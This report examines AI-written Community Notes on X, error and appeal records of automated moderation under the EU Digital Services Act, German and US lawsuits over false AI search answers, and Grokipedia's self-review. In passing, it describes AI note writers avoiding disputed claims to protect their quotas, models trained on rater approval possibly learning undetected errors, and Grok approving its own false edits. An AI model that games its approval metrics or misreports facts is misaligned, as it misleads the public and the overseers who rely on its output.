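Human participation was already falling when X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025, so AI notes can't have started the decline. In 2024, between 30,000 and 40,000 people a month wrote at least one note, and Indicator found that the number mostly declined in 2025. Of the people who wrote their first note in the first half of 2023, 63% were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

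AI notes could further discourage people from writing their own. Indicator compared people whose first note scored just above the 0.4 threshold for publication with people whose first note fell just below it, and found that publication made people 5% more likely to write another. AI notes compete for the same raters, so if they leave more human notes unrated, fewer people will get that encouragement. But a 5% effect is small, and nobody has measured how many people stopped writing because of AI notes or because they could ask Grok instead. De and colleagues found that 4.8% of the suggestions volunteers made on collaborative notes objected to any use of AI.

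R Street found no sign that AI was displacing human writers. People wrote about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month throughout its study. But the study ended in March 2026, before AI accounts wrote half of the visible notes.

Miller and colleagues argue that AI notes add to human ones. The daily number of visible notes rose by 86% between the launch of AI writers and September 2026, and in June, 42% of posts with a visible note had no human draft. They take this to mean that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. But some of those people might have written a note if the AI had not written one first, and the two cases can't be told apart from X's figures.

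Fewer human notes now seem to reach the public. For every 100 notes visible each day before the launch, there were 186 in September 2026. DiResta's *Briefing* put the share written by X's six accounts that month at 55%, or about 102 notes. That leaves 84 for all the human writers and outside AI programs, so visible human notes must have fallen by at least 16%. The two sources cover slightly different weeks, and some of the fall may continue the earlier decline. The increase in AI notes is still much larger than the fall in human notes.

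### What the raters check

Volunteers rate whether a note is helpful, which overlaps with whether it is true. They can mark a note as incorrect or badly sourced, and they do catch errors. CJR found AI notes that read as if Donald Trump were not serving a second term, and the raters kept them from appearing. Miller and colleagues cite an outside study, from before AI wrote notes, that found 97% of approved notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate.

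An AI-written note can mislead people even if raters never approve it. In October 2025, an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note saying that MSNBC's video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston was from 2017, though the video was new. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it circulated, and Senator Ted Cruz based a now-deleted post on it.

Ratings are a weaker test of accuracy when the system was trained on them. X trained one of the Community Writer's models on what people had previously found helpful, and trained a filter to predict which notes they would approve. Most of what raters like, such as good sources and neutral wording, should also make notes more accurate. But if raters tend to accept a certain kind of plausible mistake, the model will learn to make it, and the approval rate will not reveal it. To find such mistakes, someone would have to check a random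 sample of approved notes against evidence, without using the ratings. None of the recent comparisons of AI and human notes did this.

The bridging rule is also designed to allow misses to avoid false alarms. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, a rumour spread on X that a batch of 24,000 newly counted votes had included none for Spencer Pratt, the leading conservative candidate. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that about fifty notes were submitted to correct it, but none appeared, because raters could not agree. In the formula, a correction that one side rates helpful and the other rejects gets a large f_n and a low score, however good its evidence.

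Such cases may be common. R Street describes a filter that holds back notes supported mostly by one side, and its figures imply that this filter accounted for roughly 15,000 of the 22,500 AI notes still waiting for a verdict. Miller and colleagues' data suggest that scarce ratings play a larger role, since 54% of all waiting notes in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings. Under either explanation, the public cannot tell from a note being hidden whether the post is true.

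AI writers also have an incentive to avoid disputed claims, because each note that isn't approved can reduce their quota. The Community Writer's first model discards posts that seem unlikely to get a visible note, and a later filter rejects drafts that resemble recent failures. Repeated failures to correct a rumour could therefore lead the program to stop correcting it. So far, though, AI writers' political notes have become visible more often than those written by people, at 15.8% compared with 5.7% in R Street's count.

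### False claims about the midterms

DiResta built her own AI writer to correct rumours about the November 2026 midterm elections. Several models choose posts, draft notes and check one another's work, and she approves each note before it goes to the raters. Her first problem was finding evidence. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and an official may explain an incident in a public Facebook post that the bot can't retrieve. The bot has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information elsewhere. Her second problem was that an accurate, neutrally worded note could still fail with the raters.

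In October 2026 NewsGuard, which rates news sources, measured how many false posts about the US midterms had a visible note. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), an AFP report, quotes NewsGuard as saying the system "failed to flag 93.1% of false claims". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) says the figure refers to posts, not claims, and that posts spreading 23 of 27 falsehoods went unflagged.

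The 93.1% is a share of posts, because no number of claims out of 27 gives that figure (25 would be 92.6% and 26 would be 96.3%). AFP also reports that 13 posts had notes, which is 6.9% of a sample of 188 or 189 posts. Counted by claim, the unflagged share is 23 out of 27, or 85%. That is still a poor result, but a reader of AFP's report would reasonably have believed that only about one false claim in fifteen had received a correction, when the figure was closer to one in seven.

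Even the claims that received a correction may have circulated in copies without one. NewsGuard also chose claims it had already identified as false and important, and some posts may have received notes after it checked them. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard's election tracker had recorded 382 appearances of the 27 claims on 12 platforms, 55% of them (about 210) on X. The study of notes therefore seems to have used a slightly different set of posts.

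Coverage looks worse than before the 2024 election. Fortune (2024) reported then that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online speech, had found no accurate note on 209 of 283 misleading election posts (74%). The two organisations chose their posts differently, so the comparison doesn't show that AI writers made coverage worse, but it does suggest that a large increase in the number of notes has not fixed poor coverage of election claims.

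The news reports do not give the number of the roughly 175 uncorrected posts that had a draft note raters had not approved. X's public data should make it possible to count them. More AI writers, or official websites that bots can read, might help with posts that have no draft. Another AI writer would only produce more drafts for posts like those about the Los Angeles vote count, which already had dozens. NewsGuard found no visible note on any of at least four false midterm claims promoted by Elon Musk, X's owner, who has 241.5 million followers.

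## Appeal and reversal records from automated content moderation

Social media companies were automatically removing posts and videos years before AI programs wrote Community Notes. People could appeal many of these removals, and some companies published how often the appeals succeeded. No other kind of machine verdict has such a long record of challenges. Most of these verdicts concern whether a post broke a platform's rules, and only a minority whether it was true.

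### YouTube in 2020

YouTube normally uses software to find videos that may break its rules and sends many of them to human reviewers. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the reviewers clear millions of flagged videos each quarter. When the pandemic sent many reviewers home in March 2020, YouTube could either limit enforcement to what the remaining staff could check, which would leave more harmful videos up, or let the software remove videos without human review, which would take down more harmless ones.

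YouTube chose to rely on automated moderation software and accepted lower accuracy in sensitive areas such as violent extremism and child safety. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 in the first quarter to 921,000 in the second.

The table shows what happened to appeals. The 2019 figures come from Tubefilter (2020), a news site about online video, and the 2020 appeal figures come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

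| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Share of appeals | Share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 | 24,000 | 22% | 0.4% |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% | 0.7% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% | 1.4% |

Between the two quarters of 2020, the share of removals appealed hardly changed (2.7% and 2.9%), but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled. Earlier that year Matt Koval, YouTube's creator liaison, had defended the 22% reversal rate as close to Facebook's 24.2% and Reddit's 19.2%. He argued that a very high rate would suggest many wrongful removals, and a much lower one that YouTube never corrected its mistakes.

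By that reasoning a 50% reversal rate is alarming, but the rate also depends on who appeals. During the pandemic YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes for videos that no person had reviewed. Strikes are penalties that can eventually lead to the loss of a channel, so creators without one had less reason to appeal, and those who did appeal may have had unusually strong cases.

Wrongful removals increased, since YouTube said that it had knowingly accepted more of them, but their number is unknown. The 161,000 reinstatements are only a minimum, and they are few compared with the millions of flagged videos that human reviewers clear in a normal quarter. If the software removed even a modest share of the videos that reviewers would have cleared, appeals corrected only a minority of its mistakes. Creators have 30 days to appeal, according to Google's *Transparency Report*, so some appeals in one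 quarter concern removals from the previous quarter.

In September 2020 YouTube brought back more human reviewers. Tubefilter (2020) reported that Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, had told the Financial Times that the machines couldn't be as precise as people. The episode is about as close to an experiment on human review as the public record offers, because the amount of human review at one company had fallen suddenly. But the pandemic probably also changed what people uploaded, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human review.

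### The chain of review in EU law

YouTube reported these numbers by choice. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) now requires platforms to explain their decisions, hear complaints and publish figures. If Facebook's software removes a post by a user in Slovakia, for example, Article 17 requires Facebook to tell the user why, whether it used automation, and how to object. The user can complain to Facebook under Article 20, take the dispute to an independent body under Article 21, or go to court.

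Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits, and Article 40 provides for researchers' access to data. Both deal with a platform's systems as a whole and apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Step | Who does the checking | Who pays | Does the result bind the platform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons (Article 17) | The user, who learns why the platform acted | The platform | There is no ruling at this step |
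| Internal complaint (Article 20) | The platform, which may not rely on automation alone | The platform | Yes, it must reverse a decision if the complaint shows it was wrong |
| Dispute body (Article 21) | A certified outside organisation | The platform, with rare exceptions | No, but the platform must engage in good faith |
| Yearly audit (Article 37) | An audit firm that the platform hires | The platform | No, but the platform must act on the recommendations or explain why not |
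| Data access (Article 40) | Independent researchers | Usually the researchers' own funders | No, researchers publish findings and make no rulings |

The platform pays both the dispute bodies and the auditors, but their incentives differ. Users choose the dispute body, so a body that often sides with them may attract more cases and more fees. The platform chooses the auditor, so a firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The DSA removes some conflicts of interest but still lets the platform choose the firm. The audit fee can't depend on the result, and the firm can't sell the platform related services in the year before or after the audit.

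Unlike an appeal, an audit gives an opinion on whether a platform met its legal duties, and a platform can have a lawful complaints system and still get many verdicts wrong. The EU has also brought its voluntary disinformation code into the DSA framework, with regular reports and audits (Digital Watch, *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports*, 2026). But the code's commitments concern how companies act against disinformation, so keeping them doesn't establish that any given verdict was right. KPMG (2026), itself an audit firm, found no published audit report from the shopping site Temu or the pornography site XNXX as of December 2025.

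Outside researchers have had trouble getting data from the platforms. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. The law firm Slaughter and May describes public data as information visible on the platform, such as the number of likes or comments. The Commission also preliminarily found that Meta had not let users effectively challenge its moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram (EU Reporter, 2025).

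### Error rates that platforms declare

Automation removed 81% of the unpaid posts and other items that Facebook took down in the EU in the first half of 2025 (19.3 million of 23.8 million), according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). It made over 99% of spam removals and about half of those for hateful conduct, but only 11% of those for violence and incitement. Excluding spam, the automated share was 66%.

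TikTok relies on automation even more. It removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission's page on the DSA's transparency rules. Platforms now report in a common machine-readable format, which makes the volume of decisions easier to compare. Accuracy is harder to compare because two companies can report the same kind of percentage after checking their decisions in different ways.

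Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples the content it acted on and has people label each item as a violation or not. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. Because Meta picks the sample, the precision estimate doesn't depend on who appeals.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide results. The precision of removals was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gave figures of about 91% for Facebook and about 92% for Instagram by the end of June 2026.

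Meta also expressed the 2025 result as a share of everything people posted, of which it had wrongly removed less than 0.1%. Both percentages describe the same mistakes, but this one is much lower because most of the posts it covers were never under suspicion. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* gives Meta's count as at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in one quarter.

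Overall precision can also hide low precision in a smaller category. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Suppose it removed 300 million items as spam and 10 million for violence, with 90% precision in both categories. If precision on violence fell to 50%, overall precision would drop only to 88.7%. Meta therefore measures precision separately for each category when it counts wrongful removals, but the headline percentages combine all categories.

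A short failure may also not show up in an average. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled wrongful removals for what the company called a very brief period.

Precision does not measure how many violations a platform misses, and a platform can improve it by removing only the most obvious ones. Meta reduced moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025, according to an analysis by the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar, cited in a report published by the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science. That reduction would probably lead to fewer wrongful removals, whether or not the software became any better at telling good posts from bad.

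To track misses, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of content views that go to rule-breaking material. On Facebook, prevalence for nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. In March 2026, it said it was also using AI to help measure prevalence. If the models that measure violations miss the same posts as the models that remove them, the estimate will leave out those posts and understate prevalence. Meta plans to use less human review where newer models can do the work, which makes an independent human sample more important.

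TikTok's declared error rate is lower. In the second half of 2025 it removed about 112 million items in the EU. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that 93.8% of the action was automated and that 97.6% of the automated decisions were later confirmed as accurate. That implies about 2.5 million wrong automated decisions. Social Media Today quotes TikTok as saying these decisions were "confirmed as correct", which could mean that people checked a random sample or that the decisions survived an appeal. Surviving an appeal would be much weaker evidence of accuracy.

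In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 2.9 million videos in Saudi Arabia and restored 146,314, according to Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA*. In the United Arab Emirates, it removed 787,133 and restored 41,506 after successful appeals. In both countries, restored videos equal about 5% of removals, twice the total error rate that TikTok declared for automated decisions in the EU. Both figures could be correct, because the EU total includes advertisements and comments, and the error rate may differ between regions. But appeals normally reveal only some of the errors, so one would expect the share of videos restored to be lower than the declared error rate.

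Across all platforms, EU users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through internal complaint systems since the DSA took effect, and the platforms reversed almost 50 million (30%). The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) presents this as a success for users, which it is, but it also means that the platforms made tens of millions of decisions they could not defend on review.

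### Winning on the merits and winning by default

Users who don't accept the platform's answer can go to a dispute body. Nine of these bodies were certified in eight EU countries when Eder, Russo and colleagues reviewed their first reports. One of the largest is Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It asks the platform for the disputed content and judges whether the platform's decision followed its own rules. If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the Centre can rule for the user by default.

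Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when it made 10,285 decisions.

| What the platform did | Decisions after review | Overturned on review | Default decisions for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left a reported post up | About 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
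| All decisions | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

Users won 88% of all decisions, mostly because the Centre ruled for them by default when it did not have the content. When it saw the content, users won 59%. Defaults also inflated the users' win rate in the Centre's first report. RTÉ reported that users won more than three-quarters of those decisions, and that about two-thirds of those wins were defaults.

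A default doesn't show that the platform's verdict was wrong. Platforms sometimes say they can't find the content, and sometimes dispute that the DSA covers the complaint. The Sun Malaysia (2025) reported that YouTube said the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data. YouTube and the Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement.

The reviewed cases aren't a fair sample either. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended accounts. The data don't rule out that Meta found the content more easily in well-documented cases, which would mean the 35% understates how often its suspensions were wrong. The figure for posts left online depends less on the platform's cooperation, because the Centre can often open the link itself. But organisations that campaign against hate speech brought many of those disputes. Three such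 organisations brought over 1,000 of the reviewed cases and won 68% of them.

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of those where it made a substantive legal review. In disputes about restricted content where User Rights expected the platform to send the material, it had to decide 66% with information missing. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice, so all have an interest in the success of the dispute settlement system.

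The Commission reports a still lower figure for the first half of 2025, when dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. These percentages don't measure the platforms' error rates, because users choose which decisions to dispute.

### Whether a ruling changes anything

Winning a case often has no effect because the rulings aren't binding. User Rights found that platforms ended up handling content as it recommended in 64.9% of cases overall, with rates close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms. These figures include cases in which the platform had been right and didn't need to change anything. Complainants got the outcome they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta.

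Appeals Centre Europe has less information, since platforms don't consistently tell it what they did. It sent Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' disputes, and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. TikTok's better record has exceptions. In March 2026 a media development organisation disputed a video in which someone had used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about the war in Ukraine. The Centre ruled against TikTok, but the video was still online in mid-April.

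The most effective step may come before any ruling, when User Rights opens a case by sending the platform the user's explanation and letting it reverse its decision. Platforms did so in 35.8% of completed cases, though the share ranged from about 2% at one company to more than half at another. A person with a specific objection can therefore sometimes get a company to correct a decision quickly, without anyone having to prove it wrong.

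### Removed posts in Arabic

All these figures depend on people who knew how to appeal and thought it worth the effort. For *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen instead asked Arabic-speaking Facebook users to submit posts that Facebook had deleted. They made the request in May 2021, three days after a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas took effect. They got 588 responses and kept the 448 that included the full text. About 82% of the posts concerned the conflict.

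Ten Arab annotators then judged each post, both against Facebook's published rules and by their own opinion. About 60% thought the posts broke none of the rules, and 71% thought Facebook should have left them alone. Users had appealed 67% of the removals, but only 16 of the 448 (3.6%) got the restriction lifted. About 5% of appeals therefore succeeded, far below the 24.2% that Koval cited for Facebook a year earlier.

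An auditor with only the appeal record would have found 16 mistakes, but there were well over 200 if the annotators were right. The annotators may have read the rules more generously than Facebook intended, though, and a disagreement about what a rule means is not a software error. Magdy and colleagues also don't know which posts a machine removed. To check that the posts were genuine, they shared ten of them from a new account, which Facebook banned the next day. This suggests that Facebook objected to such material, but platforms are also quick to suspect new accounts.

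Magdy and colleagues found people who felt wronged through one researcher's Facebook account and readers who shared the form, and 93% of the participants called Facebook "highly biased". Only 4% of the responses came from Palestine, and 44% came from Egypt. The sample therefore can't give an error rate for Arabic posts in general. It also has no posts in other languages, so it can't show that Arabic speakers suffered more errors than speakers of other languages.

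There are still good reasons to suspect that errors fall unevenly. Companies often train moderation models on English text, as Magdy and colleagues point out, and Saju and colleagues found large differences in accuracy between languages when they tested models on fact-checks. A filter that works poorly in a language may remove harmless posts that contain a suspicious word and miss hateful ones that don't. For example, the Slovak organisation digiQ brought Appeals Centre Europe disputes about hate speech in Slovak that had mostly escaped the platforms' filters or that nobody had assessed, and the Centre overturned 84% of the decisions it reviewed. A worldwide precision figure of 91% would not reveal either kind of error in a particular language.

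### From broken rules to false claims

Few of these decisions were about whether a claim was true. In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the EU enforced the platforms' own terms, which mostly cover things like spam, nudity and counterfeit goods. EU authorities sent Facebook 1,965 orders about illegal content in that period, and none was classed as misinformation.

Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 322 misinformation disputes, 11% of its total. It upheld all 12 removals. In the other 310 disputes, someone wanted a post taken down, and the Centre ruled against the platform in 96 of them (31%), compared with 70% for hate speech. The remaining 214 posts could still be false, because the Centre checks whether a platform followed its own policy, and a policy can allow a false post to stay up. Its decisions therefore can't serve as a reference standard for testing fact-checking.

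Facebook mostly acts on false claims by showing them to fewer people. In the first half of 2025, it demoted 9.0 million items in the EU as fact-checked misinformation, about 88% of all the demotions it listed. It made 7.0 million of those demotions automatically. Facebook could wrongly match a post that corrects a false claim to an earlier fact-check, and demote it, because the post contains the same picture as the claim.

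These demotions are the closest example in the moderation record to a machine labeling claims at scale, but the dispute data hardly cover them. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about demotions and warning screens only in March 2026, the last month of its reporting period. Its record therefore contains almost no evidence of how often platforms wrongly demote true posts, though it is informative about how they handle hate speech.

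The DSA's complaint rules, in Articles 20 and 21, apply when an online platform removes or demotes content, suspends an account or cuts off payments. They probably don't cover a Community Note that leaves a post's distribution unchanged. They also don't apply to search engines, so a company that objects to an AI Overview can't use them, although the largest search engines do face audits and requests for data.

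Some of the records concern people who object to what others say about them. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 189,747 notices in the EU alleging defamation. It acted on about 16% of them, removing content under its own rules after 29,978 notices and blocking access on legal grounds after 358. Facebook says that people handle all such notices and that the median time to action is 9.2 hours across all types of notice.

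That process works because the disputed post stays where the person complaining and the reviewer can both see it. Appeals Centre Europe's default decisions show how easily review fails when the company can't or won't produce the content. A chatbot's answer may exist only in one user's conversation, and the next person to ask may get a different one. Unless the company keeps the answer or the user takes a screenshot, a reviewer would have nothing to examine. Someone harmed by such an answer can use the feedback button or go to court.

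## Individual cases: court claims and an AI encyclopedia's errors

Whichever route that person takes, they have to persuade someone that the answer is wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability in terms of the information a person needs to demand that a decision be revoked, and distinguishes two standards for that information. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that someone ought to review the decision. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to change the decision. A doctor's report to Google that its AI has confused him with another professor meets the triggering standard, while court records naming the other man would meet the overturn standard.

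Huang and Grote adopt the triggering standard for their definition. That standard suits AI answers because the operator usually holds most of the evidence about where an answer came from, so people could rarely get an error investigated if they had to prove it first.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) lists three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision-maker to reverse a decision by its own standards: the system had wrong information about the person, it left out a fact that overrides the rest, or equally well-supported models conflict. The first two carry over easily to claims about people, but the third is weaker there. If two chatbots disagree about whether someone has a conviction, that is a reason to withdraw the answer until someone checks, but it doesn't show which chatbot is right.

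### Five ways a challenge can fail

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) sorts failed challenges by what the challenger lacked. The table pairs Stewart's examples with similar cases involving AI verdicts. Stewart gives no example of a forum without standards, so the one in the table is invented.

| What goes wrong | Stewart's example | A similar case with AI verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | A company rejects an application and gives no reason | A quality filter drops a web page and its author never finds out |
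| Explanation without evidence | A lender blames "insufficient credit history", which the applicant can't check | Grok rejects a post because of unnamed "reports" |
| Evidence without a forum | A platform removes a post and offers no appeal | Someone has a screenshot of a false AI Overview, but only a thumbs-down button to press |
| Forum without standards | None | Two people request the same correction to an encyclopedia, and a reviewer with no published rules grants only one |
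| Standards without remedies | A credit bureau admits an error but doesn't update the record | A dispute body rules against TikTok over a faked newsreader, and the video stays online |

Most laws and research on explaining AI decisions address only the first failure. Stewart argues that the second matters at least as much, and supports this with 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. In the cases that had ended, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and people who obtained none won 1 of 11. Settlements of $50,000 or more counted as wins.

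These numbers are a poor guide to how much evidence would help the next plaintiff. People with weak cases often give up before they reach a court, and 17 of the 28 cases without evidence were still undecided. Stewart coded all the cases alone and settled doubtful ones by asking whether the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system. Vague cases were therefore more likely to count as lacking evidence, and they tend to lose anyway. Stewart accepts that selection explains much of the gap and presents the data as a description of where challenges fail.

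In all six cases against platforms, the plaintiffs had full access to evidence about the algorithm but still lost because Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from liability for what other people post. The outcome of similar claims over AI answers therefore depends heavily on whether the law treats those answers as other people's content or the company's own.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

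In January 2026 Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop. Anyone who accepted the suggestion could get an Overview that began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, invoices for phone calls that never took place and frequent name changes. The Overview had mixed up the publisher with other companies. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about one of those companies, did not mention the publisher.

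According to the judgment of the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), lawyers for the publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. At some point the Overview changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

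Google argued that the change had made a ruling unnecessary. The court disagreed and issued an interim injunction on 28 May, nearly four months after the first complaint. The injunction became widely known in June. It bans Google from repeating eight of the ten statements that the parent company had objected to, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Readers of that Overview already had the correction before the ruling, which added a penalty if the error comes back.

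German law distinguishes between direct and indirect responsibility for a false statement. A search engine that only lists other people's pages is indirectly responsible, so it is liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). Google claimed this protection for Overviews. It argued that the complaints had not made any violation obvious, and cited bad reviews from the publisher's customers as a basis for the Overview's statements.

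The court held Google directly responsible because the Overview answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court also reasoned that Google could have compared the text with those pages without contacting their owners, which is a much smaller job than checking the whole web. Holding Google responsible for Overviews would not endanger search, it added, because people can search the internet without them.

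Google's lawyers also said that users know AI answers need checking and can follow the links to do so. The judges replied that a newspaper is liable for a false front-page headline even if the article inside corrects it, and that Overviews would lose much of their usefulness if readers had to check every link. The judges' reply is hard to argue with, and surveys support it, since only a small minority of people say they always check AI output.

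Another part of the reasoning is that the publisher would often have had no one to sue if Google were liable only for obvious violations. No website had made the accusation, because the model created it by combining pages about different companies.

The court expects Google to check for grounding, which would catch errors like this one but not a false accusation copied faithfully from a web page. But in that case, the injured company can at least sue whoever runs the page.

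An interim injunction requires credible evidence rather than full proof and binds only the parties. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google was set to appeal. A spokesperson quoted by the magazine Security Management said that the "overwhelming majority" of Overviews are accurate and that the decision was not yet final.

### Berlin and Aachen

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a different view of AI search summaries. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, reports the court's reasoning that users understand the text as a summary of other people's websites and that Google only provides the technical framework. The firm thinks this fits better with how AI search works. But the Berlin case was about trademarks and unfair competition, and the judges had to decide whether the summaries were Google's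 own commercial communication. Another court could agree with the Berlin court on that and still hold Google liable for a false accusation of fraud.

A later case in Aachen was more like the Munich case. It involved a doctor who had been a professor at a university hospital until June 2026. On 28 August a colleague told him what came up when someone searched for his name with the German word for being released from one's duties. Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that Google's AI Mode attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits that all concerned another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google that day to explain the mix-up, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September had no effect either, and searches with other terms produced similar texts.

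The regional court in Aachen then issued an interim injunction prohibiting the false statements. Schebitz (2026), in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*, reported it on 8 October, so the doctor had an order within six weeks of learning about the problem. Although that is quick for a court, it is a long time to have a false conviction attached to his name. His complaint also seems to have met the triggering standard on the first day, since Google could have compared the answer with its sources and seen that the sources were about someone else.

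He learned of the answer only because a colleague happened to see it. He would have had no reason to search for his own name with that word. Court records therefore have the same weakness as appeals, because they contain only the errors that someone noticed and could afford to fight.

### Two American cases

The German courts could issue their orders without deciding whether Google was at fault. In the United States, a person who sues for defamation generally has to prove some degree of fault, and a public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A language model doesn't know things in the legal sense, so these cases depend on what people at the company knew and when they knew it.

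The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He alleges that its AI models made up accusations that he had committed serious crimes, including sexual assault, and continued to do so after he complained. In July 2026 the court let the case continue despite Google's motion to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers whether they would support a legal claim, so the decision doesn't establish that Google defamed him.

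The amended complaint in *Keene v. Google* alleges that false statements continued long after Google had notice of them. If this is proved, the delay could matter more than the original error, because a company that has received a specific complaint can no longer say it was unaware of the problem. For the same reason, a dated complaint to the company is useful to the person making it even if the company ignores it.

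### False claims without a claimant

Each of these plaintiffs was named in a false accusation generated by an AI system. The Munich court allowed the two companies to sue because the Overviews identified them, and only then considered Google's liability.

Many harmful errors are not about any identifiable person. If a chatbot tells people that a herbal tea can replace their blood-pressure tablets, patients may be hurt, but no one's reputation suffers. A manufacturer might sue over a false claim that its medicine is dangerous, but a false claim that a useless remedy works has no obvious plaintiff. An answer that gives the wrong closing time for polling stations could keep thousands of people from voting without defaming any of them. A person who acted on the bad advice might try a different kind of lawsuit, but would have to prove that the answer caused the injury.

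The Munich judges also found that EU data protection law did not help the publisher, because it protects people, not companies. Under the EU's AI Act, the publisher could only complain to a supervisory authority, but the Act did not replace the right to sue under national law.

Even a successful lawsuit corrects only the statements in dispute. The Munich injunction does not oblige Google to look for other companies that its Overviews have confused with fraudsters. The next company affected has to discover the error and make its own complaint, although the precedent may make its first letter to Google more persuasive.

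### An encyclopedia that checks itself

Most of the pages that Google's Overviews cite come from outside Google. In Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, a single AI system, Grok, does nearly everything. It writes the entries and decides which suggested corrections from readers to accept. According to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), the entries are captioned "fact-checked by Grok", with a note of how many weeks ago the check took place.

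Grok also came to suggest most of the edits. DiResta and Robertson (2026) found in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* that two automated accounts, "grok" and "Grok Editor", had made 57.8% of the edit requests in their sample. Even two different models share many errors, and a model that reviews its own work is likely to repeat more of them. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that on 31 January 2026 Grok suggested adding to Elon Musk's entry that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk. A batch released the day before mentioned him several times.

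### Where the entries differ from Wikipedia

Musk said on a podcast that his team had instructed Grok to correct and expand the million most popular Wikipedia articles. PolitiFact found that many of the resulting entries were copied almost entirely from Wikipedia, which its licence allows, and that the problems with sources and accuracy arose where the text differed from Wikipedia's.

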